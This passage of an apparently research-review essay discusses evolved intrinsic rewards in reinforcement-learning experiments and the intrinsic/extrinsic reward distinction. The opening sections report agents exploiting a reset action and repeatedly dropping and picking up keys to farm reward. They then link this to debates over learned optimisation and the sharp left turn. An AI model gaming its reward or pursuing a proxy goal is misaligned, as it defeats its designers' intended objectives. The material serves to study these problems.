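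Metoyer proposes one way this could happen. An agent that resets its needs often gets many small rewards and rarely reaches the goal. PPO rescales its learning signal within each small batch of experience, so the frequent small rewards may outweigh the rare large reward for reaching the goal. In the earlier study, 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with a reset reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps, but few agents learned to return to it. Turning off the rescaling could not test the idea, because agents with only the task reward then failed too.

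Penalizing the reset fixed the problem for the satiation reward. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, agents solved DoorKey in 3 of 20 runs, and with a penalty of 0.1 they solved it in all 20. Metoyer had predicted that at 0.1 they would keep pressing and solve it in only about three runs.

### What selection could not detect

The search scored each candidate reward by how well agents learned in worlds where they could not reset anything. A safer version of the winning reward that also subtracted 0.1 for each reset would therefore have received exactly the same score, so selection could not have favored it.

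The search could respond to exploits that were possible in its training tasks. In the earlier study, where every need refilled, some DoorKey agents learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly. At a refill rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents did this, while none did at the slower rates. Agents could also do this during the 2026 search, but in both winners the need for pickups never refills, so repeating them soon earns nothing. Selection may have produced this feature, though each random candidate had an even chance of having it.

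Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits, such as a reset, in the environments used for selection. With this formula, doing so would create a trade-off, because the reward for a reset at the start is the sum of the weights divided by four. Larger weights therefore increase the rewards for both useful events and the reset. A negative weight on a need lowers the reward for the reset, and can make it negative, but it also penalises the event that relieves that need, unless the relief is close to zero. The random-search winner has smaller weights, including a slightly negative one for drops, and would give a reward of only about 0.18 for a reset at the start. Metoyer tried the reset only with the CMA-ES winner.

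### The comparison with human evolution

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use human evolution to explain a possible problem with AI. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, yet people want things such as food and company, and some decide not to have children. Similarly, training might produce a neural network that pursues a goal of its own, which would lead to good results in training but could lead to bad ones elsewhere.

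Hubinger and colleagues offer two reasons why such a mismatch might arise. First, simple goals save computation. A child that cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, but a child that dislikes pain wouldn't. Second, training may not distinguish between two goals. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp, and nothing else does, an agent that wants the lamp on behaves just like one that wants to press the button. They call the comparison with evolution no more than "an evocative analogy" and rely on more detailed arguments.

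The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* that comparing evolution to AI training tells us very little. Evolution shaped the brain's reward system and way of learning, and each person's values then developed through experience. But AI training acts directly on the network that makes the decisions, so Pope considers learning within one human life a closer parallel. Evolution also could not have made people value genetic fitness, because nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept. People don't simply maximise reward, either. Most would refuse to press a button that maximised their reward but killed someone they loved.

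Pope (2023) raises a second objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that keep it aligned.) People today learned in the modern environment from the start, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then moving to the modern one. A difference between ancient and modern behaviour therefore shows what happens when the same kind of learner grows up in two different environments, not what happens when a system is trained in one and used in another. Steven Byrnes takes a position in between in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, setting out the case for concern based on human evolution but concluding that evolution is not a great analogy.

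Metoyer's experiment resembles evolution more than ordinary AI training, because an outer search chose the reward function and every agent started with nothing learned. The agents with a reset had it from their first step, so they were like people born into the modern world. The result shows that drives selected in one environment can fail a new learner in another. It doesn't show what an agent would do if it had already learned the task and then discovered the reset.

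The failure also differs from the one that worries Hubinger and colleagues, in which a capable system skilfully pursues the wrong goal. These agents were not capable, and they missed most of the available reward. They also received the task reward directly throughout training, whereas people never perceive their genetic fitness.

The experiment gives more support to the argument about the button and the lamp, which doesn't depend on evolution. Two quite different reward functions did about equally well on the training tasks, and their difference became clear only on KeyCorridor. This problem can arise with any method that selects by results, including ordinary training.

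A more direct test would be to turn on the reset for agents that had already learned DoorKey. By the end of training without the reset, agents took the action that would trigger it on only 0.004% of steps, or about once in 25,000, so they might keep solving the task for a long time before discovering what the action did.

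## Do intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in kind or in degree?

Metoyer's agents earned intrinsic reward both for picking up a key and for seeing something new. Both rewards count as intrinsic there because they are added to the task reward, but the first encourages a step towards the goal and the second encourages novelty. In 2010 Singh and colleagues concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, and *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* still cites that conclusion. Other researchers have proposed definitions under which the two differ in kind. The rewards that evolved in the earlier experiments provide a test for all of these views.

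### The argument for a continuum

Singh and colleagues reach their conclusion in four steps:

1. Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards are both primary.
2. Both exist for the same reason, which is that they raise fitness across many environments.
3. The source of the signal doesn't separate them, because both kinds depend on conditions inside and outside the animal.
4. What remains is how directly the rewarded event leads to evolutionary success, and directness has no natural cut-off.

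Their example for the last step is that sex bears more directly on the survival of an animal's genes than childhood play does, though both only predict evolutionary success. They add that, in a strict sense, every primary reward could therefore count as intrinsic.

Taken literally, this remark implies that no reward is extrinsic. It also fits animals better than the simulations. In the boxes world, fitness rises by 1 when the agent eats, so eating is itself success and the continuum has a definite end. Singh and colleagues treat eating as a stand-in for reproduction and say they could have used procreation instead. No event in an animal's life is success in this sense, since even a birth adds little to the survival of its genes if the young die.

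Selection can build rewards on memory and expectation because they work in much the same way in every generation. This answers a possible doubt about the third step, which is that curiosity and surprise depend heavily on what an animal remembers and expects. It also explains why the typical examples of intrinsic reward seem to depend on what happens inside the animal, though that dependence isn't part of the definition.

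Two years later Barto wrote more cautiously that the difference "may be one of degree". He added that the chain of causes from play to reproductive success is longer, more complex and less certain than the chain from eating. But a longer chain can also be more certain. Suppose one act leads to a meal after two steps but only one time in ten, and another always leads to a meal, but after twenty steps. Which is more direct depends on whether length or certainty counts for more, so there may be several continua instead of one.

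Barto compares extrinsic and intrinsic reward to applied and basic research. Basic research has great practical value, but that value comes later and is not guaranteed. Someone watching a single experiment might be unable to tell which kind of research it was. He still considers the distinction useful, and the psychologists' definition good enough for most purposes.

### Other ways to draw the line

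Barto had earlier drawn the distinction differently. In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2005), he and Şimşek also said that all reward is in a sense intrinsic, but their reason was that an animal's reward signals arise in its head. To keep the distinction useful, they called a reward extrinsic if it comes from a reward function for a particular problem, such as playing backgammon or dispatching lifts, and intrinsic if it comes from one that helps an agent learn a wide class of problems.

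Their example was a simulated playroom with a light switch, a bell, a ball, blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on, which takes 14 actions to bring about. The agent received intrinsic reward for changes in light and sound that it had failed to predict. This one reward led it to practise several skills, and it practised each one less as its predictions improved.

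The evolutionary framework undermines the use of generality to distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. A reward for eating is useful in every environment where an animal needs food, so the clearest example of an extrinsic reward is also one of the most general. Selection across many environments favours general rewards, whether intrinsic or extrinsic.

Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, instead examined how an agent computes its reward. They argued that the psychologists' accounts were not operational, and proposed a typology of computational approaches. Their later paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, draws on the work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne to define a situation as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends primarily on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information means. Looking for surprises of any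 kind is a typical example. Looking for food or water doesn't fit the definition, because the agent has to know which of its sensors indicates food or water.

The typology has three classes:

- Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent predicted with what happened. One version rewards progress, $e-e'$, where $e$ is the error of a prediction and $e'$ is the error when the agent predicts the same situation again after learning from it. The situation has to be the same. A robot that compared any two moments would earn a large reward for turning from a leaf in the wind, which is hard to predict, to a blank wall.
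- Competence-based rewards compare a goal that the agent set itself with how nearly it reached it.
- Morphological rewards compare several sensors at one moment, for example by how closely their signals move together.

For a world with a finite list of states and actions, the definition suggests a simple test. Give every state and action a new name and rewrite the agent's history $h$ in the new names. A reward that ignores meaning should not change:

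$$r(\sigma(h))=r(h)\quad\text{for every renaming }\sigma.$$

The exploration bonus in the worm world passes, because it depends only on how long ago the agent took the same action in the same state. The reward for being satiated fails. (The test is too strict for some of Oudeyer and Kaplan's own measures, which use distances between sensor readings.)

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a later survey, adopts their definition and contrasts it with extrinsic reward, which comes from a static function of the environment. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) likewise assumes that the extrinsic reward function stays fixed while the policy changes. But the formula for the exploration bonus also stays fixed throughout the agent's life, and only the history that goes into it changes. So "static" has to mean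 that a reward doesn't depend on what the agent has already done or learned.

Baldassarre separates the function of a motivation, meaning what it is useful for, from the mechanism that produces it. He contrasts extrinsic motivations with the most typical intrinsic ones:

| | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Getting material resources | Gaining knowledge and skills |
| What the mechanism measures | The body or the resource | What another part of the brain has learned |
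| When the benefit comes | Immediately | Later |
| How the motivation fades | It returns when the resource runs out | It goes away for good once the animal has learned |

For robots, the user's goals take the place of material resources. Baldassarre's *What are intrinsic motivations?* (2011) makes a similar contrast in terms of fitness and ties extrinsic learning signals to the regulation of the body. In *Functions and mechanisms of intrinsic motivations*, Mirolli and Baldassarre argue that intrinsic motivation serves mainly to build skills, more than knowledge. An animal needs to discover which skills it could acquire and decide which one to practise at a given time.

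Like the continuum view, Baldassarre's view holds that both kinds of reward are primary and that the boundary of the body doesn't separate them. The third row of the table is also close to directness, measured in time, but the other rows describe differences in kind.

### Four evolved rewards

The next table applies each criterion to a reward from an earlier experiment. All layouts of one grid world count as a single problem, and "extrinsic" under computation means only that the reward doesn't meet Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition of intrinsic.

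| Evolved reward | Directness | Range of problems | Computation | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking | In between | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Opening boxes | Intrinsic while they are empty, nearly extrinsic later | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic while they are empty, mostly extrinsic later |
| An action not tried recently | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Probably intrinsic |
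| First pickup of an object | In between | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |

No two criteria give the same answers throughout, and only the exploration bonus comes out as intrinsic in every column.

Drinking is extrinsic by every criterion except the one Singh and colleagues prefer, which puts it somewhere in the middle. In 2009 they called the reward for drinking extrinsic. Baldassarre's criterion fits that label much better than their preferred one does, because water is a material resource and thirst returns.

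The reward for opening boxes is a harder case for the rival definitions. Singh and colleagues presented it as their example of an intrinsic reward for play and manipulation, and agents with this reward play with empty boxes for half their lives. But the reward depends on recognising a half-open box. If the agent's perceptions of half-open and closed boxes were swapped, the wrong event would be rewarded, so the reward fails the renaming test. A monkey's enjoyment of a puzzle would pass if it came from surprise, so the computational criterion classifies the two rewards differently even though the resulting play might look the same.

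Whether classified by directness or by function, this reward also changes category when food arrives, although the reward function stays the same. While the boxes are empty, opening them teaches the agent a route that will be useful thousands of steps later. Once food arrives, opening a box can lead to a meal at the next step. Both classifications therefore depend on the environment and the time in the agent's life, while Oudeyer and Kaplan's depends only on the reward's formula.

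The exploration bonus is less clear-cut than its row in the table suggests. Baldassarre recognises "other" intrinsic motivations, which help an animal gain knowledge without measuring what it has learned. His example is novelty based on counting visits, and the bonus in the worm world is similar. But what the agent learns there, such as which corridor is empty, stops being useful as soon as it eats again, so the lasting benefit of the bonus is food. The bonus also fades and returns like hunger. It is 0 when the agent repeats an action immediately and reaches nine tenths of its maximum after ten steps.

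By contrast, the agent is rewarded only for its first pickup in each episode, as if that satisfied its curiosity. Judged by how rewards fade, the pickup reward looks intrinsic and the exploration bonus looks extrinsic, the reverse of what Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion implies. But the pickup reward differs from curiosity in other ways. It comes from a need that falls, as hunger does, and it is available again in the next episode even if the agent has long since mastered picking things up.

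Metoyer also had to separate this reward from the task reward by hand. In two of the three tasks, the agent succeeds by picking up a particular object, so a pickup can be a step towards success or success itself. The program gives no intrinsic reward for a pickup that completes the task. Of the four needs, only the one for new views is intrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, because it depends on whether the agent has seen exactly the same view earlier in the episode, whatever the view contains.

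### Does a shared origin settle the question?

Two rewards can have a common origin and still differ in what they do and how they work. Hearts and kidneys, for example, both evolved because they raised fitness, but hearts pump blood and kidneys filter it. This is the best reply to Singh and colleagues, who conclude that no hard and fast features distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward computationally. Their conclusion is about mechanism, so an argument from origins can't establish it. In their own worm experiment, the formula alone is enough to distinguish the two terms of the winning reward, because one depends on whether the agent has just eaten and the other on its history of actions.

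Defenders of the continuum can answer that sorting reward formulas is easy, but the categories should match the behaviour that psychologists wanted to explain. A definition of intrinsic reward that excludes an evolved reward for manipulating empty boxes seems to leave out the kind of behaviour Harlow observed in monkeys. Also, if two reward functions produce the same behaviour in every environment where selection acts, they have the same fitness even if their formulas differ, so selection can't favour one over the other.

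But the two rewards may lead to different behaviour in new environments. Suppose jars replace the boxes. A reward tied to half-open boxes is now useless, while a bonus for untried actions still gives the agent a reason to try opening the jars. Knowing a reward's mechanism therefore helps predict behaviour in new environments in a way that knowing its directness in the old ones does not. However, the evidence is mixed on whether ignoring meaning helps a reward transfer. On Metoyer's held-out task, the evolved reward for pickups, drops, toggles and new views did much better than a pure novelty bonus, although the objects were of familiar kinds and the search had not tuned the bonus.

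The continuum thus describes well how rewards relate to fitness, but agents could still compute intrinsic and extrinsic rewards in ways that differ in kind. Even that difference has borderline cases. Oudeyer and Kaplan require only that interest depend "primarily" on comparing information, so it could also depend partly on what the new thing is, as when an animal enjoys new foods more than new stones. They also count a reward for familiar, predictable situations as intrinsic, though they note that it typically wouldn't make an agent explore. Such a reward would compare information but do little for knowledge or skill, so it would be intrinsic under the definition by computation but not under the definition by function.

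Some of the researchers involved have agreed on a common description. Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, including Barto, Mirolli and the psychologist Richard Ryan, wrote in *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (2014) that intrinsic motivations help an animal acquire knowledge and skills that it can later use to raise its fitness. This combines Baldassarre's function with Singh and colleagues' indirect route to fitness, but leaves open which would decide a case like drinking, where the two give different answers.

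### What reward corresponds to in an agent

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, offer a theoretical reason to question the shared assumption that both kinds of reward are primary. They agree that evolution ultimately produced both. But they draw on a hypothesis that patterns of brain activity copy themselves, vary and compete within a single life, and they suggest that these patterns could include reward functions. A reward that arose this way would be neither inborn nor learned by association with food. They acknowledge that such mechanisms are hypothetical.

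Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolutionary theory alone can't explain what makes something an agent. To explain that, they use theories of the origin of life, which describe how a system sustains and copies itself. If they are right, rewards that help sustain the body might have a special status that a continuum of directness doesn't capture. That would support Baldassarre's distinction between material resources and knowledge.

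In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk given in May 2026, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in people. De Font-Reaulx starts from two demands, that reward should be simple enough to match the inborn signals that drive learning and that it should be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. Standard reinforcement learning uses one number for both.

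One answer, nativism, identifies reward with inborn signals from things such as food, sex and injury. Singh and colleagues use "primary reward" in a similar sense, but they also include play and exploration. De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism would make love or science only a means to more of these signals. It also implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them.

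Another answer is that reward consists in achieving goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. On this view, much of what adults do for its own sake would not depend on primary reward. But acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning already needs an objective, which the goal was supposed to provide. Such goals also work very differently from a primary reward like the taste of sugar.

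De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, called basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and pursue, just as signals from the eye are evidence about how far away an object is. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though its taste has not changed. An agent that pursues basic value would have no reason to press the button, because it would regard the resulting signals as misleading, much as people discount an optical illusion once they understand it.

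Learning from such evidence works under certain conditions, one of which is that the reward signal equals basic value on average. If basic value were healthy eating and the signal were sweetness, the agent would never learn the right values. Evolved rewards would often fail this condition if basic value meant fitness, since Samuelson and Swinkels showed that the fittest reward for an agent that misreads its information is distorted. De Font-Reaulx instead defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation. We can explain the behaviour of a man who pursues holiness without deciding whether holiness exists. But this definition makes it hard to say when a reward signal is biased, because there is no independent measure of basic value to compare it with.

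If this account is correct, the pleasure of eating and the pleasure of solving a puzzle are two sources of evidence about the same quantity. They may differ in reliability, which would be a difference of degree. The account is harder to reconcile with the psychologists' definition, because de Font-Reaulx holds that every motivation aims at basic value, so nobody would eat or solve puzzles purely for the sake of the activity.
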